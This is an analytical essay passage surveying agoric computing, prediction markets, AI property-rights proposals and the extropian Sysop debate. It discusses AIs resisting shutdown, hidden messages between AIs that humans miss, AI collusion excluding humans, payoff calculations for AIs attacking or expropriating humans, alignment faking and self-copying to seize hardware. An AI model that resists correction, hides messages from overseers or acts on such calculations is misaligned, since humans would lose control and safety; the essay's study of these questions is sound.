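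They thought human markets already involve less predation than nature does. They pointed out that ecology textbooks chart who eats whom, while economics textbooks chart who trades with whom. The comparison is weak evidence, because economists set out to study trade and leave most theft and war to other disciplines.

Encapsulation does not prevent monopolies, slumps or fraud, or pay for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. Miller and Drexler didn't claim it would, and they didn't think voting would help much either, because a rule of "one object, one vote" would lead to huge numbers of programs created only to vote. They were more interested in letting programs choose among competing legal systems, an idea close to Bell's polycentric law.

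### The layer underneath

The prediction of less predation follows almost by definition, since Miller and Drexler assumed a market in which nobody can take anything by force. In practice, it depends on whether someone can build such a system and keep it secure, which the market cannot do for itself. *Markets and Computation* explains that security consists of things that programs are unable to do, and that adding software on top of a system doesn't remove any abilities from the software below. A program running underneath the market can therefore ignore its rules and "wreak havoc" on everything above.

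Hardware can fail in the same way. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could change data in neighbouring parts of a memory chip by repeatedly reading its own part. In 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that let one program read another's private data. *Comparative Ecology* had predicted that computing resources would have no equivalent of pollution, but the 2014 result comes close, because one program's normal use of its own memory can corrupt another's data.

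Competition makes the problem harder because, if the richest programs multiply fastest, a program that discovers how to forge money will multiply faster than programs that earn theirs by trading. EURISKO's self-crediting rule exploited a scoring system in much the same way. A currency that programs cannot create removes that loophole, but it also makes any remaining flaw in the currency extremely valuable to exploit.

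Security may also be one of the public goods that markets undersupply. Miller and Drexler knew of no strong example of a public goods problem in computing, but shared security software looks like one. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, the free software that protected much of the web's traffic. The project had been getting about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies started to fund it only after the flaw had exposed their users.

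A layer that works exactly as written can still fail to protect what people think they own. Blockchains enforce property rules in advance, much as Miller and Drexler proposed. In 2016 someone exploited a mistake in the code of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained about $50 million worth of its currency. The withdrawals obeyed every rule the computers enforced. People then had to decide what the rules should have been, and most Ethereum users switched to altered software that gave the money back.

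A market among programs could still work, since human markets survive a good deal of theft and operating systems keep most programs apart most of the time. But if the layer that separates programs is imperfect, something like police and courts must deal with the breaches, and the direct market then loses much of its advantage over human markets. Miller has worked on the foundations ever since, and Agoric, where he is chief scientist, lists many of his papers on secure programming languages and contracts that run as software. The description of his talk in Foresight Institute's *Computational Markets & Agoric Systems* still calls the security of the systems people use to cooperate "extremely bad".

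### Prices for opinions and forecasts

Others in the extropian circle wanted to put prices on things that ordinary markets leave out. In the late 1990s Alexander Chislenko, who worked on software that recommends music and films, proposed a "hypereconomy" in which software agents would constantly make small payments to one another. An agent might pay a fraction of a cent for another user's opinion of a film, and earn it back by selling its own user's opinion. People don't charge for such things because arranging the payment would take more effort than the opinion is worth. Software could reduce that effort, which would move the boundary that Coase described between what people trade and what they handle in other ways.

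Chislenko also wanted agents to communicate both what they would pay for something and how much it was worth to them. This would give producers far more information than a price does. It would also give agents a reason to lie, since a seller who knows that you value a 5-dollar film at 20 dollars may raise the price. Ordinary prices avoid part of this problem because buyers only have to reveal that they will pay the asking price.

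In the early 1990s, Robin Hanson described "idea futures" in *Extropy*, which put a price on whether a claim is true. If the claim is that a certain drug will pass its trial by a given date, a bank sells a pair of coupons for one dollar. One pays a dollar if the drug passes and the other pays a dollar if it does not, so the bank always owes what it has received. People then trade the coupons. If the first sells for 30 cents, its price implies about a 30% chance of success. Someone with good reason to think the chance is 50% can expect to make 20 cents on each coupon, and their buying pushes the price up towards 50 cents.

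Hanson hoped that this would reward people for being right about scientific disputes rather than for being eminent or persuasive. In 1990 he set up a small market of this kind at Xanadu, a hypertext project where Miller also worked. Idea futures extend Hayek's argument to knowledge that no ordinary price reflects, such as the chance that a new technology will prove dangerous. But they need a clear question and a trusted judge, and traders must expect to be alive to collect their winnings. A coupon that pays out if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its owner, so its price would reveal almost nothing about the risk.

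### From software to society

The 1988 papers praise markets in general, but most of their specific claims are about software. Miller and Drexler wrote that there was no moral case for the freedom or dignity of "simple programs", which should have independence only because it makes the system work better. They listed several reasons why a harsh market might be acceptable inside a computer but not outside it. For example, programs do not suffer when they go broke, and a user can make or delete copies of a specialised program without anyone losing a livelihood. They also wrote that selection among programs would resemble "social darwinism" more than the history of human societies does.

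These reasons do not apply to the population the extropians expected. An upload is a person as well as software, and evicting it for unpaid rent could kill it. The same might be true of an AI that had experiences. So the case for agoric computing does not by itself justify running a society of digital people on the same rules.

Miller later made a separate case for society at large in *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, 2022), which proposes that humans and AIs cooperate voluntarily, with no single ruler. The book treats civilisation as a game that each generation inherits and passes on. It was published by the Foresight Institute, which Peterson and Drexler helped to found. In an updated version of the book, Duettmann (2024) calls the aim "Paretotropian", meaning that society should keep moving in directions that make some people better off and nobody worse off. She takes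 voluntary exchange as a rough guide to those directions, because people usually agree only to exchanges that they expect to benefit from.

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter on AI, describes civilisation as an existing superintelligence that combines the abilities of many people and institutions and largely serves human interests. On this view, bringing AIs into civilisation gradually is safer than building one supreme AI and hoping that it has good values. Humans have never agreed on what is good, but a framework for trade does not require them to. The chapter's model is the US Constitution, which gave officials limited powers and set institutions against each other so that liberty would not depend on rulers being good.

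The book's boldest claim is that if future intelligences can pursue their goals only by voluntary means, "we need not worry about their goal structure". That condition is very demanding, and the book spells out much of what it requires. Computer security must hold however intelligent the attacker is, and no single player may grow so large that the rest of the world cannot restrain it.

Physical force is the other difficulty. In 1988 Miller and Drexler wrote that software has no problem of who watches the watchers, because encapsulation rules out force, but bodies and power stations have no encapsulation. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* therefore proposes "multipolar active shields", networks of sensors and automated defences that would detect and stop attacks, such as those using engineered viruses. The parts of the network would watch one another, and together they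 would have to be strong enough to defeat any part that went rogue. The sensors would encrypt their data to limit abuse, but they might need to monitor small laboratories down to the level of molecules. The authors are "aghast" at that much surveillance and offer it as a last resort.

In Hayek's terms, the shield is a constructed order. It would also face a harder problem than the secure layer in a computer, because its parts could punish or obstruct violence but not make it impossible. The reasons given for preferring many watchers to one include the danger that the wrong people would capture a world government. The proposal includes no working example of a shield.

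Consent is a weaker safeguard when one side understands much more than the other. The 1988 argument relied on customers being wary, and the Foresight Institute chapter describes an experiment that shows how hard that could become. De Witt and colleagues gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to disclose the news, but let it talk about the weather. When asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers just found the remark strange, but a second AI worked out the hidden message and changed its recommendation.

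AIs might be able to read one another's source code and prove how they would behave, which humans cannot do. Andrew Critch and colleagues have suggested that such programs could cooperate even where game theory normally predicts cheating. People could then make binding agreements through their own transparent AI agents. But AIs could also make agreements among themselves that leave humans out. The chapter advises vigilance against this but does not say how humans would prevent it.

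## Whether shared law and property would protect humans among stronger AIs

Robin Hanson, who proposed idea futures, thought humans could live safely beside far more capable AIs if both obeyed the same laws. He made the case in 2009, after asking his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want. Most wanted weak ones that were easy to kill and had no values of their own. Experts he had met at a workshop a few days earlier would accept powerful robots, but insisted that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had overlooked shared law, which he considered most important.

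### Choosing a country to retire in

Suppose you had to leave your country and choose another. Hanson thought you would want a country where your skills earned money, good things were cheap, and theft and violence were kept in check. He doubted that you would look for one with sickly, stupid people, or compare surveys of national values. If you were retiring, your skills would matter less, but you would still want your savings to be safe.

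Hanson argued that as long as AIs are not vastly more capable than people, humans should want them to be as able and law-abiding as possible, because such AIs make the best partners. Later, he argued, humans will be like retirees, with little to sell and dependent on AIs respecting their property. If the same law keeps the peace among AIs and between AIs and humans, he expected human savings to buy a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world. He allowed for some exceptions, for example that a large new group of voters could change the law or a very unhappy group could revolt.

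The comparison shows what protections humans would need, but gives little reason to think they would get them. A retiree moving abroad can choose a country with a good record and leave if it turns hostile. The locals also expect to grow old, and robbing foreigners may cause trouble with the foreigners' own governments. Humans among much stronger AIs would have no powerful government to protect them and perhaps nowhere to go.

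In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposed that courts enforce retirement and bequest contracts strictly and for everyone, so that the practice became deeply rooted. Later generations, including AIs, would then hesitate to break old contracts for fear of undermining the contract law their own society relied on. He thought this would be easier and safer than trying to prove that an AI, and every AI it later built, would keep benign values.

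### Values are better, but rules are easier to check

The AI researcher Katja Grace examined Hanson's claim in two posts. In one she granted that, in principle, an AI that shares your values is a far better partner than one that only trades with you, because it helps you even when you can't pay. She compared the difference to that between buying from the world economy and having a world economy that wants above all to please you.

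She still thought that law would, and should, get more attention, because outsiders can't easily tell what an AI values. If an AI is much cleverer than you, you can't predict how it will pursue a goal, so you can't tell from its behaviour whether it has the goal you hoped for. It is easier to check whether it follows simple rules. People already treat companies this way. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a firm gives its workers proper breaks, but could hardly work out whether its policy on breaks was the best one for everybody's values.

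Her conclusion depends on how AIs gain power. Rules matter more if AIs improve gradually and no single one outgrows the rest of society. If the first powerful AI takes control of everything almost at once, only its programmers ever have a say, and their best protection is to get its values right. Yudkowsky's Sysop, a hypothetical guardian that prevents harm to anyone, depends on its programmers getting its values right.

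Rules may not cover a harm until after it has happened. In Grace's own example, a company told to make red paint cheaply may pollute a river because nobody had forbidden it. Legislators can then write a new rule, but they may not get a second chance with a much more capable AI.

### When taking human property would pay

Grace's other post starts with a simple calculation. Let *V* be what human property is worth to the AIs that might take it, *C* the cost of taking it, and *T* what the AIs would gain by leaving humans in possession and trading with them. Taking the property pays if:

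*V* − *C* > *T*

Once AIs can use resources much better than humans, *V* is large and *T* is small, so humans lose. Grace objected that this treats the matter as one AI dealing with one person. In a society of many agents, robbing one group also affects the law that protects everyone else.

She described law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Two things keep the promise stable even if nobody is kind. First, anyone who wants to break it has to recruit a majority in secret, and each person approached has good reason to report the plot. Second, a successful plot would show everybody that a majority can rob a minority, so many of the winners would have to worry about being in the next minority.

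To include that worry, let *p* be the chance that the robbery later costs the AIs their own property, and *L* the value of that property. Taking now pays only if:

*V* − *C* > *T* + *pL*

Suppose human property is worth 100 to the AIs, taking it would cost 10, trade with humans is worth 5, and the AIs own 1,000. The result depends on *p*:

| Chance that the AIs lose their own property | Expected loss | Net gain from robbing humans |
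|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 85 |
| 5% | 50 | 35 |
| 8.5% | 85 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | −15 |
| 20% | 200 | −115 |

When AIs own ten times as much as humans, an 8.5% risk of losing their own property is enough to make robbing humans a bad choice, so a fairly small risk protects humans. But if humans own 1,000 and the AIs own 100, the AIs gain from robbery even if they are certain to lose everything they had before. Fear for their own property therefore restrains AIs least when they own little. At first, human strength may keep *C* high enough to deter them anyway. The dangerous period would come if AIs became strong before they became rich, which is a reason to let them own things early.

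Much also depends on what determines *p*. Grace thought that a sharp line between humans and AIs would be dangerous, because AIs could rob everyone on the human side and treat this as a special case that set no precedent. She therefore favoured a wide variety of AIs and human-machine mixtures, with plenty of trade and friendship across the boundary. On this view, separate legal systems for humans and AIs would be a terrible idea. Hanson wanted humans and AIs to share one set of institutions for the same reason.

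Grace was less sure how much of the present stability comes from law and how much from human compassion. Nobody robs left-handed people for being left-handed, but most people wouldn't want to even if it were legal. She suggested looking at groups that many people would gladly rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression was that even they usually do better than they would without law, though she had not studied it closely.

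### Salib and Goldstein's game

The most detailed recent version of the argument is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They start from present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. They consider AIs that can plan, want somewhat different things from humans, and could plausibly win or lose a fight with them.

A company that owns such an AI will want to replace it with one that serves the company better. The AI cannot achieve its goals if the company shuts it down, so it has reason to resist, and the police and government would take the company's side. A limited attack by either party would invite retaliation, so each has reason to strike hard enough to disable the other for good. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a prisoner's dilemma:

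| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, when they could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects to be shut down.

A right not to be deleted or reprogrammed would not reliably protect humans. Salib and Goldstein suppose that under such a law humans would exploit AIs rather than destroy them, with a payoff of 1,500 for an obedient AI and 3,500 for humans. The AI would then do better by obeying than by attacking (1,500 against 1,000), and humans would do better by exploiting the AI than by leaving it alone (3,500 against 3,000). But if the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The AI would also doubt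 that humans would keep a promise that costs them money, especially if they feared that it was growing stronger.

Contracts work differently because both sides gain from them. Humans and AIs can make ordinary bargains, such as trading an hour of computing time for help with a vaccine, but they cannot rely on a peace treaty, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. When a court will enforce a bargain, Salib and Goldstein assign each side 3 points if both keep it and 2 if someone breaks it, so both keep it. An attack would bring 5,000 points but end all trade, and each side would earn more than that from 1,667 bargains.

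For this to work, an AI also needs property rights, or its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. And it needs to be able to sue those who damage it, because otherwise humans could threaten it instead of making it offers. Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations already have all these rights without being human or sharing everyone's goals.

Extropians such as More and Bell had expected reputation to provide much of the enforcement. Salib told Filan in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP, in June 2025, that reputation works best in small, close communities where people deal with one another repeatedly. Large economies need strangers to make commitments, which is hard for an AI to do if its owner can legally take its property.

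### How far the game supports the conclusion

The figure of 1,667 bargains depends on the model's odd assumption that an attacker's total is 5,000 whenever it attacks, which means it gives up everything it has earned by trading. In the appendix's smaller example, each round of cooperation earns 4 points and an attack earns 10. The appendix concludes that three rounds of cooperation are better because they earn 12. But an AI that had traded for two rounds would already have 8 points, and if it could keep them and then attack, it would finish with 18.

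Unless war would destroy an attacker's past earnings, peace depends on how much trade still lies ahead. At 3 points a bargain, at least 1,667 profitable bargains must always remain to deter an attack. The prospect of human obsolescence is therefore dangerous well before humans become obsolete. If both sides can roughly predict when trade will stop being worthwhile, each has reason to attack before then, and earlier still because the other can make the same calculation. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. They argue from comparative advantage that human labour could stay useful to AIs for a very long time, and accept that their scheme fails if it does not.

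Impatience matters too, but Salib and Goldstein leave it out, saying that including it would generally just mean more rounds were needed. That is true only for very patient players. If each bargain is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/0.001, or 3,000 points, and never reaches 5,000. To reach 5,000, the value can fall by at most 0.06% a round. With one bargain a day, this comes to about 20% a year, so an AI that saw more than about a one-in-five chance each year of humans cutting it off would do better to attack. The points and the 20% figure are arbitrary, but the example shows that the AI must trust humans to keep trading.

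Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome alongside peace, just as mutual cheating did in More's repeated game. Let *q* be the chance that humans attack, and suppose that peaceful trade is worth 5,100 points to an AI. Trading then gives the AI 5,100 × (1 − *q*), while attacking gives it 1,000*q* + 5,000 × (1 − *q*), so it should attack if *q* is above about 9%. If trade is worth 10,000 points, it should attack only if *q* is above about 83%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant rights early, before AIs are dangerous, because giving up some control over AIs that humans could still dominate is a sacrifice, which makes it a believable sign of good faith.

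They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but they come from humans dealing with other humans, and none tests what happens when one side no longer needs the other and could defeat it with little loss to itself.

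### Property for people with nothing to sell

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would leave humans alone even if human work lost its value and people lived entirely on their investments. He credits Hanson's "Prefer Law to Values" as an earlier piece on the subject. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He would give wages, property and the right to refuse work to AIs that have lasting goals of their own, which he did not think current AIs had. Humans would own land, shares and computer companies, but would no longer own such AIs.

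Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose private and state property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution, take it all and win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that every other owner would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. He points to Russia under War Communism, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and grain. In an interview with Filan (2026, *48*), he said industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

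Russia was also fighting a civil war, so those figures overstate the effect of expropriation alone. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the country needed. Salib and Goldstein give a similar example from Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants could not recover loans to imprisoned traders and became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants.

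Henry VIII's seizure of the English monasteries in the 1530s is closer to the case Assadi needs. The monasteries owned a great deal of land, and tenants did most of the farming. When the Crown took the land and sold much of it, farming continued and the buyers' titles held. The victims were a distinct group whose labour was easy to do without, and other landowners mostly saw a chance to buy land.

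Filan made the same objection in general terms. AIs could agree to protect everyone who does useful work and no one else. Assadi answered that AIs would become obsolete too. In Assadi's example, weak, medium and strong AIs all have jobs, but the weak ones know that newer systems will one day replace them. They will then be owners who produce nothing, just as humans are, so a rule that lets others rob unproductive owners would be bad for them too.

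This is probably Assadi's best argument, but it depends on how AIs age. Filan suggested that it may be much easier to upgrade an AI than a human. Assadi asked why humans, perhaps as uploads, could not be upgraded as well. Another possibility does not depend on upgrading. An AI that mainly wants some result in the world could hand its money and its goal to a newer AI and shut down, so it would have no retirement to protect. It would first have to build or choose a successor that really shares its goal, which is the problem humans now have with AI. If AIs cannot solve that problem either, they have reason to defend the property rights of the obsolete, but solving it would remove much of that reason.

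Assadi also argues that if AIs could keep their wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building AIs that wanted to repay it, so it would profit from making them well disposed towards their makers. This conflicts with his main argument if the AIs gladly hand over everything they earn, because they would then have no savings to lose in a revolution. If they hand over only part, they would have some savings, but making an AI willing to repay a debt falls well short of making it care about people.

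### A law for AIs only

AIs could need law among themselves and still exclude humans from it. *on owning galaxies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that many AIs might recognise one another's property because they would lose more by fighting, but that humans would not be part of their agreement. Property has always depended on somebody's power to defend it. The Aztecs owned a great deal of gold, but the Spanish were militarily stronger and took it.

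Assadi replies that conquerors seldom take everything. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands under British rule until 1948. He thinks total expropriation is most likely when a much more powerful society suddenly meets another with which it shares no institutions. His clearest case is Tasmania, where British settlers found no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with, killed much of the native population and removed the survivors to a penal settlement. He argues that AIs that grow up inside human companies and courts would be in a different position. Their relationship with humans would be more like Amazon's with a man who sells ice cream on the beach, whose property is safe even though Amazon is far better organised.

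However, the ice cream seller and Amazon share a government that is stronger than both. The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi's argument. They had treaties with the United States and had taken up modern farming, as Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged, but Andrew Jackson's government removed them anyway in the 1830s. Assadi blames racism and too few police to keep settlers off Cherokee land, and he argues that breaking the treaties was a mistake that made later wars with other tribes more costly. He may be right about the costs, but white Americans went on trusting their own land titles because they understood that the removal did not apply to them. As Grace feared, a sharp boundary kept *p* low for the people taking the land.

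Assadi doubts that the natural division in a conflict would be AIs against humans. Most ways of dividing the world do not lead to war, and future conflicts might set one mixture of humans and AIs against another. He thinks denying AIs rights makes a division between AIs and humans more likely, as slavery did between slaves and free people. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

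AIs might find it hard to organise a single expropriation. According to bargaining theory, even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree because they hide information from one another or cannot bind their future selves. Assadi expects AIs to reduce both problems but not eliminate them. Neural networks are hard to interpret, so an AI may prove little by showing another its code. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. The harder AIs find it to trust one another, the more they need ordinary property law, which makes humans safer.

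This reply is weakest when many AIs are copies of the same model. Copies may want exactly the same thing, unlike rival firms, which have different owners and compete for the same money. If a handful of models did most of the world's work, their millions of running copies could act like a few very large agents, which would find it much easier to conspire and share the proceeds. Salib and Goldstein's game treats all AIs as one player, which they say may be realistic when the first such system appears, but Assadi's argument needs many players with different goals.

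### Losing property without a crime

AIs might be able to take what humans own without breaking any law. If they could vote, they would soon be a large majority and could do this through a high enough tax on land or energy. A commenter on Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal. The AIs would subsidise oxygen for everyone who already needed it and charge the market price to anyone who came later. The commenter also noted that a burst of inflation could wipe out savings held in money.

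Denying AIs the vote would close that route for a time. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and resident non-citizens generally have secure contracts without full political rights, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of dealing with them. Humans under AI rule would have the same protection, but it fades if the weaker party has little to offer.

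According to *on owning galaxies*, a vastly more intelligent AI could also talk people into signing away their property in a valid contract. Courts already have a partial remedy, since they often let children cancel contracts and can set aside bargains obtained through undue influence. Applying it to contracts with AIs would require a judge who could recognise the manipulation and did not rely on the same AIs for advice.

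Developers already train models on written specifications that include obeying national law. According to one reply to the essay, if that training worked and kept working as the models grew more capable, property might survive simply because the AIs went on following their rules and nobody found time to replace the system. Another participant in the discussion doubted that training on a document written for chatbots would make a superintelligence want to follow it. If the training did work, respect for the law would itself be one of the AIs' values, so law would no longer be an alternative to giving them the right values. Developers who could instil that respect could presumably also instil a rule against killing people, which would also protect those who own nothing.

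### Which rights, and who keeps the off-switch

Rights that let AIs trade also let them accumulate power. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI might keep the peace while moderately strong, use its earnings to become overwhelmingly strong, and then attack when humans had no chance of winning. They would therefore forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, with penalties that outweigh the gains from violations. They would also deny AIs the rights to privacy and to reproduce freely. Humans could further deter an attack by preparing a device that would cripple advanced chip production in response, since losing the chips would probably hurt AIs more than humans.

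This all assumes that humans can still detect and punish violations. While they can, shared law gives them some protection beyond their own strength, because it offers both sides a peaceful option that benefits them more than fighting. Salib and Goldstein say that if AIs are too strong to punish and have nothing to gain from trade, granting or withholding rights makes no difference.

Other recent proposals differ on how much control humans should give up. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI ownership of its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) and of the computing power it needs to exist. These rights would be inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity. The paper argues that incentives would keep the arrangement stable even if the AI had only pretended to accept human values to obtain its rights.

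*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that humans could give an AI rights and still keep the power to turn it off. Courts already balance one person's rights against another's, and the state can restrict even basic liberties if it follows a fair procedure. Switching off an AI with rights would take more legal steps than switching off property, but an AI that expected a hearing might be more willing to cooperate than one that expected its owner to delete it on a whim. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that an AI, unlike a person, can go offline for a while without permanent harm, so a court could order a pause first and hear the case afterwards.

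A pause with a hearing seems the more workable approach, though it helps only if the AI cannot evade the switch and believes the court might rule in its favour. An inalienable claim to computing power would be risky even with a well-behaved AI, because AIs can copy themselves. If every copy counted as a new person with a right to the hardware it ran on, an AI could acquire other people's computers by copying itself onto them. If the copies counted as one person, a court would have to decide whether a crime by one of them justified switching off a million others. *Against Coercion* leaves how to count copies to public debate.

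## The case for a single guardian and the replies to it

Courts and off-switches are useful only if someone survives a crime to use them. Around 2000, members of the extropian mailing list began to argue about what would protect people once a single agent could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, expected the answer to be a "Sysop", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer.

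The Sysop would be a superintelligent AI that controlled matter at the lowest level, much as an operating system controls a computer's memory. Humans, uploads and other AIs could do what they liked with their own share, but an attempt to hurt somebody without their consent would fail. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* that someone who pointed a gun at him would get an "API error", the message a program receives when it requests something the system does not allow. Miller and Drexler had relied on encapsulation to rule out theft among programs, and the Sysop would have extended it to bodies and buildings.

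### Why survival gets harder as agents multiply

Brian Atkins, who also worked at the Singularity Institute, thought that "all it takes is one Blight to wipe us out". (The Blight is a hostile superintelligence in a novel by Vernor Vinge.) To see the force of this, suppose that each of *n* independent agents has a chance *p* of destroying everyone in any given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody does so for *t* years is:

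(1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If *p* is one in a million, the chance of getting through a century looks like this:

| Agents able to destroy everyone | Chance that everyone survives 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

Suppose a guardian has only a 30% chance of working, but removes the danger if it does. On these figures, it is the better choice once there are more than about 12,000 such agents. Atkins was worried about six billion. For that many to have a 90% chance of avoiding the disaster for a century, each could have no more than about a one-in-six-trillion chance of causing it in any year.

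In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) imagined a thousand people who all want to become superintelligences. If they fight, each has a 0.1% chance of winning, whereas a trusted Sysop might have a 30% chance of working. The 0.1% figure assumes a war with exactly one survivor. If there is a chance *c* that the thousand find a stable peace instead, each one's chance of surviving is *c* + (1 − *c*)/1,000, which exceeds the Sysop's 30% once *c* is above roughly 30%. So the calculation adds little to Yudkowsky's belief that peace among superintelligences is very unlikely.

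A list member called sayke suggested several ways such a peace might come about, including flight to another star, stalemate and mutually assured destruction. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could outrun a superintelligence, and that mutual deterrence would not work even for nanotechnology (engineering at the molecular scale). He didn't explain why in that message, but a likely reason is that the victim might be unable to hit back, as in More's repeated game.

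Sayke also disliked giving up personal control. Yudkowsky replied that people already have no control over their neurons or quarks, and that staying in control means using whatever tool is most likely to work. He considered the Sysop such a tool, and thought the human instinct to see it as a rival was mistaken.

### A prediction and not a goal

Yudkowsky insisted that the Sysop was a forecast, though many readers took it for a plan to install a machine dictator. His goal was a "Friendly AI", one that would keep caring about people as it grew more intelligent, and he expected such an AI to decide for itself whether a Sysop was necessary.

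Jim Fehlinger asked what would happen if the Sysop went wrong after a very long time, and whether its clients could leave together. Yudkowsky (2001) answered in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* that a Friendly superintelligence would drop the arrangement if it saw it failing, and people could then go their own way. If the arrangement was unnecessary from the start, the AI would never adopt it. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, a message from that December, Yudkowsky (2001) called the scenario "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". He thought it worth discussing because it showed that war among superhuman minds had at least one conceivable solution.

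Eugen Leitl, another member of the list, objected that building an entity that makes such a decision is itself a decision. This seems right, because Yudkowsky accepted that his team would have to build an AI that could take sole charge if necessary. Even if the programmers left the use of that power to the AI, they would still be creating the power to impose a Sysop, and anyone who feared it had little reason to be reassured.

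By June 2002 Yudkowsky had stopped promoting the scenario and wished he had never raised it, because people kept picturing a tribal chief. The Singularity Institute had already removed nearly all references to the scenario from its website. Atkins said the new term was "Transition Guide".

### Sandberg on information and undecidable threats

The most substantial criticism came from Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher in computational neuroscience. In *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, Sandberg (2001) compared the Sysop to the old hope for an enlightened despot. To rule well, a despot needs accurate information about what everybody wants, which no human ruler can have. A superintelligence would have the same trouble, because it would need to handle about as much information as the society it ruled. It would have to grow whenever some other system became more complex, so either growth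 would have to stop or society would end up spending most of its resources on monitoring itself.

Atkins (2001), in a reply under the same title, thought the guardian only had to be as intelligent as the most complex single entity it watched. It would study each new thing once, remember the result and place copies of itself wherever they were needed. The guardian would then be a steady overhead, like electricity or government.

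The disagreement is partly about how much computation the guardian would need. Suppose it needs *m* units of computation to watch each unit, and must watch its own activity as closely as everyone else's. Its share of all computation is then *m*. If *m* is 1%, hardly anyone would notice the loss. At 90%, the rest of society would have a tenth of the total, and at 100%, no guardian could be large enough.

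The value of *m* depends on the harm to be prevented. A computer's memory protection takes very little computation because it checks only whether a program is reaching outside its own area, without understanding what the program is for. Stopping a bullet might also take little. But to recognise that a series of ordinary laboratory orders will end in a plague, or that a contract is a swindle, the guardian has to follow the reasoning of the people involved, which could take nearly as much computation as the reasoning itself. Atkins's stored results would help if most agents were copies of a few originals, but much less in a society of people who keep redesigning themselves.

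Sandberg's second objection was that some threats are undecidable, meaning that no finite computation can determine whether they are dangerous. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A program might, for example, search for a number with some odd property and release a virus if it finds one. A guardian would have to either accept some risk or forbid everything it could not prove safe, including a great deal that was harmless.

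Atkins asked for an example and suggested that the Sysop could simulate anything it came across. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a program that never stops would also run forever in the simulation, and the guardian would never get a result. But the guardian could let the search run and block the release of the virus, just as an operating system blocks a forbidden action without having predicted it. Undecidability is therefore a serious problem mainly for harms that are impossible to recognise or stop once they have begun. A society of many independent defenders would face the same problem, but Sandberg thought it had the advantage of being spread out. If a single guardian came across something deadly while searching for threats, it might bring down a population that it had not allowed to disperse.

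### A society that produces its own countermeasures

Atkins asked what stable state could exist other than a Sysop or total death. Sandberg replied, "Stable states are dead states." He preferred a society that keeps changing, in which disasters happen but countermeasures also emerge. He also questioned whether any technology is so instantly devastating that only a very few people can be trusted with it.

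His proposal changes the assumption in the table above that the danger from each agent stays constant. If the total risk of extinction stays at 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 0.004%. If the risk starts at 1% but falls by a twentieth every year, the chance of surviving forever is about 82%. A society without a guardian can therefore be safe in the long run if its defences improve faster than the number of dangerous agents grows, but that is hard to count on when the agents are software that can copy itself.

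Sandberg called his alternative a "self-organised critical state", a term from physics. The usual illustration is a sandpile that grows one grain at a time until one more grain can set off a slide of any size. The comparison is awkward for him, because some slides involve the whole pile, and people can invent countermeasures to a disaster only if someone survives it. Sandberg admitted that his picture was messy and hard to analyse, but he thought this put it at an unfair disadvantage against ideas that are easy to state, such as the Sysop or the computer scientist Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies.

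Atkins did not think a messy future would be safer or more attractive. He compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. The Sysop would stop people from using a powerful technology against others, but not from owning it. He also pointed out that having survived the nuclear age so far is a poor guide to a world in which billions of individuals hold much greater powers.

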